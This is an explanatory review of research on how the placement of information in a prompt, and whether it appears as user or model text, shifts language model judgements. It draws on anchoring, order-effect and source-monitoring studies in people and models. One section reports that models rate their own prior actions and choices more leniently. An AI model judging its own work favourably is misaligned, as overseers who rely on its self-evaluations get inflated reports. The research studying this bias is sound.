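# How the placement and source of information in a prompt affect language model reasoning

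## What placement and source mean, and how their effects are measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and the text they continue includes the whole conversation so far, from the developer's instructions to the assistant's own replies. Researchers have found that a model may reach a different conclusion from the same information when that information is moved within the text, or when it appears as the model's own earlier writing instead of something a user supplied.

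Placement is where a piece of information appears relative to the other information and the question. Source is who or what appears to have supplied it, which may be a user, a document, a tool, another model or the model itself. People seldom choose either carefully. A user pastes a report above or below a question out of habit, and a programmer asks an assistant whether code is safe in the same conversation in which the assistant wrote it. Psychologists have studied similar effects in human judgement for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. An "anchor", for example, is a number or suggestion that a person encounters before making a judgement and that may shift the judgement towards it.

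### What a model reads

Software first cuts the text into tokens, short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a few digits or a comma. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. Any information that is not in the context has to come from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training.

In a chat, the context is divided into turns. Markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the system (standing instructions, usually from the developer), the user, a tool such as a search engine, or the model. Most papers call the model's turn the assistant turn. The model receives the turns and markers as one long sequence, and nothing in it verifies who wrote each part. An experimenter can therefore write a sentence into the assistant turn that looks as if the model produced it. This is called prefilled text, and many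 experiments in this field depend on it.

The model writes one token at a time, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. This constraint, called causal attention, is also one of the explanations for position effects. The model can use a remark at the top of a prompt while processing everything below it, but if the remark comes at the end, the model has already processed the rest without it. Each token the model writes joins the context, so a guess made early in a reply becomes part of what the model reads for the rest of the reply, alongside the facts the user typed.

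Even simple experiments can mix the effects of information from the user and from the model. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) ask a model how many fjords Norway has and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. The model replies with one word, and the user then repeats the question without the number. When the model gives its estimate, the context contains both the user's 2,500 and the model's own "Higher" or "Lower", and either could have moved the answer. Their other format avoids this problem by using a single user turn, which mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks for the weight of a pelican.

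### One sentence in four prompts

Suppose a user describes a building repair and asks a model to estimate its cost in thousands of dollars. The sentence "a colleague puts the cost at 80" can appear before or after the description, and in either the user's turn or one of the model's earlier turns, which makes four possible prompts. The estimates below are invented. Without the sentence, the model's average estimate is 50.

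| The sentence stands in | Before the case description | After the case description |
|---|---|---|
| the user's turn | 52 | 56 |
| the model's own earlier turn | 54 | 66 |

Each row isolates placement, because only the position changes. Moving the sentence later adds 4 in the user's turn and 12 in the model's. Each column isolates source, and moving the sentence from the user's turn to the model's adds 2 when it comes early and 10 when it comes late. The two factors interact in these numbers, since late placement adds 8 more in the model's turn than in the user's. A researcher who had run only the top-left and bottom-right prompts would have found a difference of 14, but could not have told how much of it came from placement and how much from source.

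Real prompts are harder to match than those in the table. To put the sentence in the model's turn, the experimenter has to split the user's text, which gives these conversations more turns than the others. For a fair comparison, the experimenter has to give every version the same breaks, for instance by adding a neutral model reply to the versions in which the user supplies the sentence.

Moving the sentence below the description also brings it closer to the question, so the effect might come from the order or from the distance. Filler text can help separate these explanations, but only partly. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint that tests 12 models on estimation questions, places the anchor in each position of an eight-sentence context in which the other sentences give background information. This keeps the length constant, but moving the anchor further from the beginning still moves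 it closer to the end. Only contexts of varying length can separate the effects of those two distances.

In the bottom row of the table, the turn marker attributes the sentence to the model, but its wording attributes it to a colleague. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, call a statement in the text about who wrote something explicit attribution, and authorship that must be inferred from the structure of the conversation implicit attribution. The four prompts vary only implicit attribution. Varying explicit attribution would mean leaving the sentence where it is and changing its wording to "you put the cost at 80".

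### Why source is hard to separate from placement

In ordinary use, placement and source vary together. A model's own text comes late in the conversation, after the material it responds to and often just before the next question. It is also in the model's own style, so the model assigns its word sequences high probability. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traced models' preference for their own output to this familiarity, finding that models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them. When a model keeps its earlier answer, the cause may therefore be the turn marker, the late position or the familiar style. The model may also have reached the same answer again from the same evidence, which often happens whether or not the first answer is in the prompt.

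Text in these experiments is either on-policy, meaning the model under test produced it, or off-policy, meaning it came from another model, a person or the experimenter. Off-policy text gives the experimenter control, since every model can receive the same passage in every condition. But a passage in a style unlike the model's may not affect the model as its own writing would, even inside the model's own turn. On-policy text is realistic but differs in content and quality from one model to the next. A common compromise is to record what a model wrote and replay it, word for word, in different turns.

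Khullar and colleagues use both kinds in a study of whether models judge their own actions leniently. In their baseline, the user presents an action, such as a piece of code, in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the same action appears in the model's turn, and the user then asks for the rating. In the same-turn format, the model acts and rates the action within a single reply. The baseline and previous-turn versions contain the same action, but they differ in more than the turn marker because the baseline also starts from a clean context.

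The study therefore needs further comparisons to narrow down the cause. One changes only the stated author and keeps the baseline format. Another has models rate their own and one another's work in the same format, which shows how much the ratings depend on whether a model actually wrote the text. In a multiple-choice version, the experimenters prefill each answer option in turn as the model's choice. If the later ratings rise equally for every prefilled option, the gain comes from seeing any option marked as chosen. Only an extra gain for the option the model would have picked itself points to a preference for its own choice. The experimenters could not insert an action into the same reply as the rating for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, partly because the companies' interfaces do not allow it and partly because the model's reasoning would then not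 match the action.

Studies that manipulate a number have a similar problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines models that see an earlier score before they score other systems' output. It compares a baseline prompt, a prompt framed as a revision, and a prompt with a full template of anchoring information. The full template usually lowers scores more than the revision framing does. But the two prompts differ in more than the number, so, according to the paper, the difference in their scores does not measure the effect of the number alone.

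### The anchoring index and other measures

The most common measure of an anchor's pull goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor. From those answers they took a low anchor at the 15th percentile and a high one at the 85th. Other participants then judged whether the true value lay above or below one of these anchors, and gave their own estimate. The anchoring index compares the resulting estimates:

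anchoring index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If the mean estimate is 35 after an anchor of 20 and 50 after an anchor of 80, the estimates differ by 15 and the anchors by 60, so the index is 15/60 = 0.25. An index of 0 means that the anchors did not affect the mean estimate, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at about 0.4 to 0.6.

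The index can be calculated without an unanchored estimate, but it doesn't show how much each anchor moved the answer. In this example, the index is 0.25 whether the unanchored estimate is 40 or 35. If it is 40, each anchor pulled the answer a quarter of the way towards itself (10 of 40 units for the high anchor and 5 of 20 for the low one). If it is 35, only the high anchor moved the answer.

Research on advice uses the one-sided version of this calculation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) defines the weight of advice as the final estimate minus the initial estimate, divided by the advice minus the initial estimate. This ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. If a language model gives its initial estimate in the same conversation, its own number is already in the context when the advice arrives, so the experiment partly tests the effect of source.

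Authors also compute the index itself in different ways:

- Huang and colleagues use medians, discard the highest and lowest 15 per cent of answers, and take the absolute value. Estimates of 50 after the low anchor and 35 after the high one, which run against the anchors, would then also score 0.25.
- Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, takes logarithms of all four numbers, so that a doubling counts the same for small and large quantities. The example above comes to about 0.26 on that scale.
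- For unrelated numbers such as the slot machine's 114, Huang and colleagues measure relative error, the average proportional change between answers with and without the anchor. A move from 40 to 50 scores 0.25, and so does a move from 40 to 30, whatever the anchor was. Since a model's answers vary from run to run anyway, some relative error would appear without any anchoring, and the authors also require a statistically significant difference.

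On some measures a lower value means stronger anchoring, so the direction of each scale matters when comparing papers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which one option is correct and another matches the anchor. It subtracts the logit of the anchor's option from the logit of the correct one. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. The difference falls as the anchor's option gains on the correct one.

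### When a shift is justified

None of these measures shows by itself that a model has made a mistake. A colleague who has priced similar repairs has relevant knowledge, so an estimator who ignored the colleague's figure of 80 would be discarding evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites the view that well-meant advice, formed independently of one's own estimate, generally deserves about half the weight. This follows statistically if both parties are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. With an initial estimate of 40 and advice of 80, the best combination is then 60. If the estimator's typical error is twice the colleague's, the best weight on the advice rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 72. The output of a random-number generator deserves no weight. Yet people give some weight even to numbers they know to be wrong. In an example that *What have I just done?* takes from Jacowitz and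 Kahneman, people's estimates of the Mississippi's length differ depending on whether they are first asked if it is longer than 2,000 miles or longer than 70.

The same reasoning sets different standards for placement and source. Moving the colleague's figure from above the case description to below it adds no evidence, so the estimate should normally stay the same unless the order carries meaning, as it does with a later correction. Changing the source can change how much evidence a number provides. If the 80 is the model's own earlier estimate from the same description, it adds little information, and a model that treats it as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice.

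Jhang builds the distinction into the measurement. Each item presents the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source, and the difference between the two anchoring indices measures how far the model discriminates between the sources. A large difference doesn't prove accuracy, because the anchors in both versions are wrong by a factor of 1.5, and a model that can recall the true value does well to ignore them all. In trial runs, three of the six model configurations could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang downgraded the planned anchoring tests for those configurations.

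How much a model knows about a quantity can completely determine the result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on general-knowledge quantities and on quantities for invented commodities. The median index was exactly 0 for the real quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones. Bose points out that using the anchor may be rational for an invented quantity, because it is the only information in the prompt, even though the high index looks like extreme anchoring. Items on which a model has partial knowledge would test bias better, but Bose's experiment had none.

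## Human experiments on anchoring, order and memory

Many anchoring experiments on language models copy a procedure that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. The anchoring index is therefore (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

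In another experiment in the same paper, the anchor came from the participants' own calculations. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from that partial product, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8.

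### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explained both results by insufficient adjustment. On this account, a person starts at the anchor, moves in the direction that seems right and stops on reaching a plausible value. Someone who finds anything between 25 and 45 per cent plausible would stop near 25 when starting from 10, and near 45 when starting from 65.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that adjustment can explain anchoring only if the anchor lies outside the range of acceptable values. They cite an experiment in which prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900. All of these prices were plausible, so people had no obvious reason to adjust away from them.

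Another explanation of anchoring is selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is 3,000 miles long and thinks of facts that would fit, such as its running from the north of the United States to the south. Those facts then come to mind more easily when the person estimates the length. In this account, the anchor affects the estimate through the information it brings to mind, and the number alone has little effect.

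Strack and Mussweiler tested this idea on 32 students, who answered questions about either the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. Each student compared one dimension of the building, such as its height, with an anchor number, and then estimated either the same dimension or a different one, such as its width. If the anchor number alone caused the effect, changing the dimension would make no difference. The table gives the mean estimates in metres and the anchoring indices calculated from them.

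| Building (low and high anchor) | Same dimension: after low, after high | Index | Different dimension: after low, after high | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg Gate (25, 150) | 30.0, 82.5 | 0.42 | 32.3, 45.0 | 0.10 |
| Cologne Cathedral (60, 320) | 88.8, 272.5 | 0.71 | 101.3, 105.5 | 0.02 |

The anchor had much less effect on the other dimension, as selective accessibility predicts. However, each mean came from only four students.

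Another of their experiments measured response times in 67 students. After a plausible anchor, the students took longer to make the comparison but less time to make the estimate than after an absurd one, as if the comparison had already brought the relevant facts to mind. Absurd anchors also affected the estimates. Students who first considered whether Gandhi lived to 9 estimated his age at death as 50 on average, and those who considered 140 estimated it as 67. Selective accessibility explains this less well, because rejecting 140 requires no knowledge of Gandhi beyond the fact that he was human. Strack and Mussweiler suggest that when the anchor is absurd, people may start at the edge of the plausible range and test whether that value could be right.

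### Anchors that people generate themselves

Adjustment takes effort, so people who are paid for accuracy should move further from the anchor. Decades of experiments found little sign of this, and many psychologists concluded that people don't adjust from anchors at all. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, argued that this conclusion was premature because experimenters had supplied the anchors. Someone trying to work out when George Washington became president may think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and count forward. Epley and Gilovich call such a starting point a self-generated anchor. When their participants explained their answers aloud, they mentioned adjusting only from self-generated anchors.

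*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) reported that paying participants moved their estimates further from anchors they had generated themselves, but not from anchors they were given. It proposed that people adjust from self-generated anchors, while supplied anchors work through selective accessibility. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) attributed the remaining error to people no longer adjusting once they reached a plausible value.

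In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) argued instead that people adjust from both the anchors they generate and the anchors they are given, but usually know which way to adjust only from the ones they generate. Someone who starts from 1776 to estimate when Washington took office knows the answer must be later. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles may guess "longer" and then worry about having gone too far, so paying them for accuracy could move the estimate in either direction.

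The researchers first tested whether people think they have adjusted far enough from an anchor. Students estimated the population of Colorado after seeing an anchor of 10 million. Among students who had to guess whether the true population was higher or lower than the anchor, 31 per cent thought their estimate was still too close to it, compared with 48 per cent of those who were told.

In the main experiment, 249 students answered ten questions with supplied anchors. The experimenters told some students whether each correct answer was above or below the anchor, and offered some a chance to win $100 for accuracy. The prize moved estimates further from the anchors only among students who knew the direction. The average anchoring index was 0.51 when the direction was unknown and 0.32 when it was known.

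Simmons and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which people generated their own anchor but were unsure which direction to adjust from it. They asked some participants for the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human and others for the average body temperature of a bobcat, expecting both groups to start from normal human temperature. After giving a first answer, participants could revise it for a chance at a prize. Estimates of the human record moved away from normal temperature by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, while estimates for the bobcat moved back towards it by 0.21.

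These results suggest that knowing which way to adjust from an anchor matters more than where the anchor came from. Later experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and making errors found similar behaviour with both kinds of anchor. Simmons and colleagues don't reject selective accessibility, since an anchor can both bring certain facts to mind and serve as a starting point for adjustment. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* also defends the view that both processes occur.

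### Why a model's earlier answer is a different kind of anchor

In this research, a self-generated anchor is a number that a person comes up with and knows to be wrong. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes it as "known to be close to the right answer but in need of tinkering". For example, someone estimating when Washington took office might start from 1776, knowing that he took office later. A model's earlier answer also comes from the one making the judgement, but it isn't equivalent to a self-generated anchor, because the model gave it as correct. Unless new evidence has arrived, nothing indicates whether the true value is higher or lower.

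The model's position is therefore closer to that of the participants who did not know which way to adjust. Based on the evidence from Simmons and colleagues, even a person with no special attachment to an earlier answer might stay near it.

In another experiment by Simmons and colleagues, which is a closer human comparison, 127 students answered eight questions, then saw their own estimates again and could revise them for a chance at a prize. When the original anchor was implausible, which made it obvious which way to adjust, the revised estimates moved away from it by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. When it was plausible, they moved back towards it by 0.07, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody saw the same estimate attributed to another person, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of source.

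The blackboard experiment matches a different part of a model's output. A student who has multiplied 8 × 7 × 6 knows that the result is incomplete and the answer must be larger. An intermediate step in a model's written reasoning may be a partial result of this kind, but a final answer in an earlier turn is not. People also have to remember what they said unless someone shows it to them, whereas the model's answer stays in the context word for word.

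### How well anchoring replicates

The basic anchoring effect has a strong replication record. The first Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014), which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, replicated the effect using Jacowitz and Kahneman's estimation tasks. *The Robustness of Anchoring Effects on Preferential Judgments* notes that the effects across the project's 36 samples were stronger than in the original study.

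Claims about what strengthens or weakens anchoring have replicated less well. In an experiment with 48 participants, Epley and Gilovich reported that warning people about anchoring made them adjust further from self-generated anchors. In three later samples of about 200 people each, the warning had no consistent effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that lists another failed attempt and one with mixed results. In the mixed one, *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024), Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found robust anchoring but advised caution about the factors said to change its strength.

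Neither explanation is secure. FORRT's entry on *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* reports that Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to reproduce a key result for selective accessibility, though that result came from a different paper than the 1997 experiments. For the adjustment explanation, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in only one direction. A matching anchoring index is therefore little evidence that a model and a group of people reached their estimates in the same way.

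The evidence is much weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people happen to see but do not have to compare with anything. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that people's sales estimates were 0.30 standard deviations higher for a phone named P97 than for one named P17. According to FORRT's entry on *Incidental environmental anchors*, the second Many Labs project repeated the study and found a difference of 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shanks and colleagues (2020) also found no significant incidental effect, although their experiments did produce standard anchoring. Two large replication attempts listed in FORRT's entry on *Subliminal anchoring* also failed to find an effect from anchors shown too briefly for people to notice.

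Selective publication may explain much of the earlier evidence. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, used the distribution of published results to estimate how many tests would be significant if researchers reported them all. Among the published tests of incidental anchoring, 73 per cent were significant, but the estimate for all tests was only 6 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that chance alone would produce.

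Experiments on language models use both kinds of anchor. Huang and colleagues' question about Norway's fjords follows the standard procedure. Their other format uses a slot machine number as an incidental anchor, and a model that responds to it would not be reproducing a well-established human bias.

### Order effects in memory

In anchoring experiments, people usually see the number just before they make an estimate, although a 2026 experiment varied the number's position. Most of what psychologists know about placement comes from research on memory and on how people revise beliefs.

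In *The Serial Position Effect of Free Recall*, Murdock (1962) presented participants with lists of 10 to 40 words, one word every one or two seconds, and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. They recalled the last words of a list best, and this advantage extended over about eight words. They remembered the first three or four words better than those in the middle, where recall was roughly level. Psychologists call the advantage at the start primacy and the advantage at the end recency.

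*Two Storage Mechanisms in Free Recall* (Glanzer and Cunitz, 1966) showed that primacy and recency can be separated. Participants heard lists of 15 words and recalled them either immediately or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. Ten seconds of counting weakened recency and 30 seconds removed it, but primacy remained. In a companion experiment, presenting the words more slowly improved recall of the early and middle words but not of the last few. Glanzer and Cunitz concluded that the last words were still in a short-term store when recall began, and that counting displaced them. On this account, the early words had already entered long-term memory, helped by extra rehearsal.

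Bjork and Whitten (1974) complicated this explanation. They had participants do arithmetic before and after every pair of words in a list. The arithmetic after the last pair should have cleared the short-term store, yet the recency effect returned. One interpretation is that the effect depends on how the delay before the test compares with the gaps between items, so a longer final delay reduces it less when the items are further apart.

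Serial position effects are among the most reliable findings in memory research. Zwaan and colleagues reproduced them online, even with participants who had done the same task before (*Participant Nonnaiveté and the Reproducibility of Cognitive Psychology*, 2018).

A language model could show a similar curve, but for different reasons, because its context doesn't fade while it reads and it doesn't rehearse the early words. Filler text between a list and the question adds distance, as the counting task does, but the model can still read the list.

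### Order effects in judgement

Remembering a fact and giving it weight are different things, and the best-known theory of order effects in judgement doesn't depend on forgetting. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, describe a belief as a number that each piece of evidence adjusts:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

When people judge whether a claim is true, the reference point is zero, so supporting evidence has a positive value and opposing evidence a negative one. The weight of the evidence depends on the current belief, with opposing evidence having more effect when the belief is high, because there is more to take away, and supporting evidence having more effect when it is low.

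Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees two equally strong items, one worth +0.4 and the other −0.4. In the simplest version of the model, the weight for supporting evidence is one minus the current belief, and the weight for opposing evidence is the current belief. If the supporting item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 and then falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. The later item has more influence in both orders, even though the person remembers both items perfectly.

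This calculation assumes that the person updates after each item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call step-by-step judgement. If people judge only at the end, they can combine the evidence and make a single adjustment. Hogarth and Einhorn expect this to produce primacy in short series of simple items, meaning that early items count for more. When the items are complex, they expect people to update after each one even if asked for a judgement only at the end, which again produces recency. In long series, they expect later items to have less influence as people tire or become less sensitive to new evidence.

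Bergus and colleagues (1998) found that the order of information affected doctors' estimates of the probability that a patient had a urinary tract infection. The medical history and physical examination suggested an infection, but the laboratory results suggested otherwise. The family physicians in the experiment gave a new estimate after each part. Those who saw the laboratory results last gave an average final estimate of about 51 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent for those who saw them first.

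Studies, including research on auditors, have repeatedly found recency effects when people judge step by step, but have found primacy effects less consistently when people judge only at the end. The theory implies that experiments on models need to control the timing of questions as much as the order of evidence, and researchers have since compared how this timing affects people and models.

### Memory for one's own words and choices

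Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, compared people's memory for words they produced with their memory for words they read. Participants either read a complete pair on a card, such as "rapid–fast", or saw "rapid" with the first letter of the second word and a rule, such as "synonym", and supplied the second word themselves. Across five experiments, they remembered the words they had generated better. The advantage appeared in both recognition and recall, and under every rule tested, including opposites and rhymes.

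The effect has replicated well. Bertsch and colleagues (2007) combined 86 studies and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, although experiments with made-up or unfamiliar words have sometimes found little or no advantage. But people who remember a word better don't necessarily remember its context better. Jurica and Shimamura (1999) had participants hold a simulated conversation with several faces on a screen, reading some statements and answering some questions. Participants remembered their answers better than the statements, but were worse at remembering which face went with each answer.

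Such errors fit the theory in Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993), which holds that memories don't reliably record where they came from. People infer the source from qualities of the memory, such as how much visual detail it has or whether they recall the effort of working something out. They can therefore mistake something they vividly imagined for something they saw. The theory covers many tasks, so no single replication can settle it, but experiments support its central claim that source judgements depend on what people check.

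Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed participants a picture and then a text that mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Participants who only had to say whether each object had appeared in the picture often accepted objects from the text. The error disappeared when participants had to say whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither. Zaragoza and Lane (1994) later found that people can still misattribute suggested objects even when asked about their source.

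Chat models have turn markers, which human memory lacks. The markers may be false, as they are with prefilled text, but the model doesn't have to infer them from how vivid a memory is. If a model confuses sources, the confusion must therefore come from how it uses the markers or from other cues, such as style.

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, applied source monitoring to decisions. Participants chose between two options, each with a list of good and bad features. Later, they had to say which option each feature had belonged to, or whether it was new. They tended to assign good features to the option they had chosen and bad features to the one they had rejected. Mather and colleagues called this choice-supportive memory. Language model researchers have borrowed the term for a different effect, in which a model is more confident in an option it has already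 chosen. This can happen without any error about the options' features, because the descriptions may still be in the context.

In an experiment close to a human version of prefilled text, Henkel and Mather (2007) gave some participants false reminders of which option they had chosen. The participants' memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had picked the other one. Other researchers have also found this bias, called choice-supportive memory, but it has not had the large multi-laboratory tests that anchoring has. In a review, Lind and colleagues (2017) distinguished the misattribution of features from selective forgetting, distorted facts and wholly false memories, which are easy to confuse in experiments.

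## Experiments that move a fact through a long prompt

People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. To test whether language models show a similar pattern with long texts, researchers put one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones and ask a question that the passage answers. They move the passage from the top of the prompt towards the bottom, keep everything else the same, and plot the model's accuracy against the passage's position. If the model used every part of the text equally well, the line would be flat. Researchers often call this kind of experiment a needle-in-a-haystack test.

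Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each preceded by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, which they called documents. Exactly one document contained the answer. The others looked plausible because they were the passages that a search program ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 documents, by the position of the document containing the answer.

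| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Relevant document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the paper's well-known U-shaped curve. With the relevant document in tenth place, it did slightly worse than with no documents, when it had to rely on what it had learned in training. But the prompt with documents included an instruction to use only the search results, which may have kept it from giving answers it already knew. The other models' curves were flatter or shaped differently. Accuracy varied by less than 5 points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B did better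 when the document came early but hardly any better when it came late.

The U shape remained when Liu and colleagues chose the irrelevant documents at random, and when they shuffled the documents and told the model that the order was random. They also tested models without natural language, giving them up to 300 pairs of random strings and asking for the string paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle, although the task only required copying. Among the Llama-2 models, the smallest did best only when the relevant information was at the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones did best when it was at either end.

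### Why later experiments disagreed

Some later experiments found no dip in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that experiments with prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens had found the dip, while one with prompts of about 100,000 tokens had not. They suspected that the dip depended on the share of the model's context window (the largest number of tokens it can read at once) that the prompt filled.

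They tested six openly available models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and used irrelevant text to fill between 6 and 100 per cent of each window. The relevant text stood at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. From the three accuracies they calculated:

- primacy = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle
- recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle
- dip = primacy + recency if both are above zero, and otherwise 0

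Position can still affect accuracy when the dip is zero. If accuracy is 90 per cent when the fact is at the beginning, 70 in the middle and 85 at the end, primacy is 20 points, recency is 15 and the dip is 35. If accuracy at the beginning then falls to 65, the dip drops to 0, even though accuracy is still 15 points higher at the end than in the middle.

In the experiment, the dip in the middle was largest when the prompt filled about a quarter to two fifths of the window, and it shrank sharply once the prompt filled more than half. Recency grew until the halfway point and then levelled off. Primacy held roughly steady up to that point and then faded, until information at the beginning was no easier to use than information in the middle, and sometimes harder. In a full window, accuracy tended to rise from the beginning of the prompt to the end instead of following a U shape.

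The comparison across models supports measuring prompt length as a share of the context window. A prompt of 8,000 tokens fills the window of Llama-3-70B but only about 6 per cent of the window of Llama-3.1-70B, and Veseli and colleagues found similar trends in both when they measured length this way. If only the number of tokens mattered, the change would occur at the same number of tokens in both models.

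Other experiments with long prompts have found the same slope. In *HELMET* (2024), a test collection with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with information near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with information in the middle than at the start. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage for information near the end when models answer questions about computer code, especially in the old business language COBOL. With 128,000 tokens of COBOL, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-405B on open-ended questions fell to 40 per cent when the relevant code was at the start.

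Differences between tasks also explain some of the disagreement. If a test spreads the evidence evenly through the prompt, no single position can stand out. Moving the evidence also has less effect if the model can answer partly from what it learned in training. In short prompts, accuracy can still be highest when the evidence is at the beginning. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) repeated the 20-document design with one model and 40 questions, and found the highest accuracy when the relevant document came first. With that document kept first, going from 10 to 30 documents made almost no difference.

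*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a model may need the middle of a prompt even if it uses it poorly, so deleting the middle may remove the answer. The dip therefore doesn't support some developers' conclusion that the middle is the best part to delete when a prompt is too long.

### Results for newer models

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted a paragraph of invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that models could not know the answers from training. They placed the paragraph at ten depths in each of ten prompt lengths, up to the longest each model accepts. They asked some questions about facts stated in the paragraph and others about conclusions that followed from those facts.

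The four models behaved very differently. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat found stated facts almost perfectly at every depth, even though Gemini's longest prompt contained a million tokens. ChatGPT-5-mini did well at most depths but fell to about 80 per cent when the fact was halfway through the text. Claude-4.5-haiku had the clearest U-shaped curve, and its accuracy on questions that required a conclusion fell to nearly 50 per cent in the middle. The share of the context window filled can't alone explain these differences, because every model received prompts that filled the same shares. Most of these models are smaller and cheaper than their makers' flagships, so the results may not apply to the flagships.

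An instruction could make position matter more. In one version, the prompt told models that if the answer was not in the text, they should say they didn't know. In prompts of maximum length, this lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy on stated facts from 89 to 72 per cent. The model declined to answer even though the facts were in the text, and these failures were concentrated in the middle and later parts of prompts that filled more than 60 per cent of the context window.

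### Finding a fact and reasoning with it

A model can fail to reach a conclusion because it missed a fact or because it combined the facts badly. To separate these causes, Veseli and colleagues wrote two questions for each text. One text states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

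When models answered the retrieval question correctly, they also answered 72 to 82 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly, depending on the model. When they got the retrieval question wrong, they answered only 35 to 52 per cent correctly, no better than guessing between true and false. Position also had much less effect on reasoning after a correct retrieval answer, and for some models almost none. Veseli and colleagues concluded that most of the effect of position on reasoning comes from a failure to find the facts. This evidence is correlational, and a prompt may make both questions hard for the same reason. The relevant facts were also in one block, which made them easier to combine than facts in different parts of a document.

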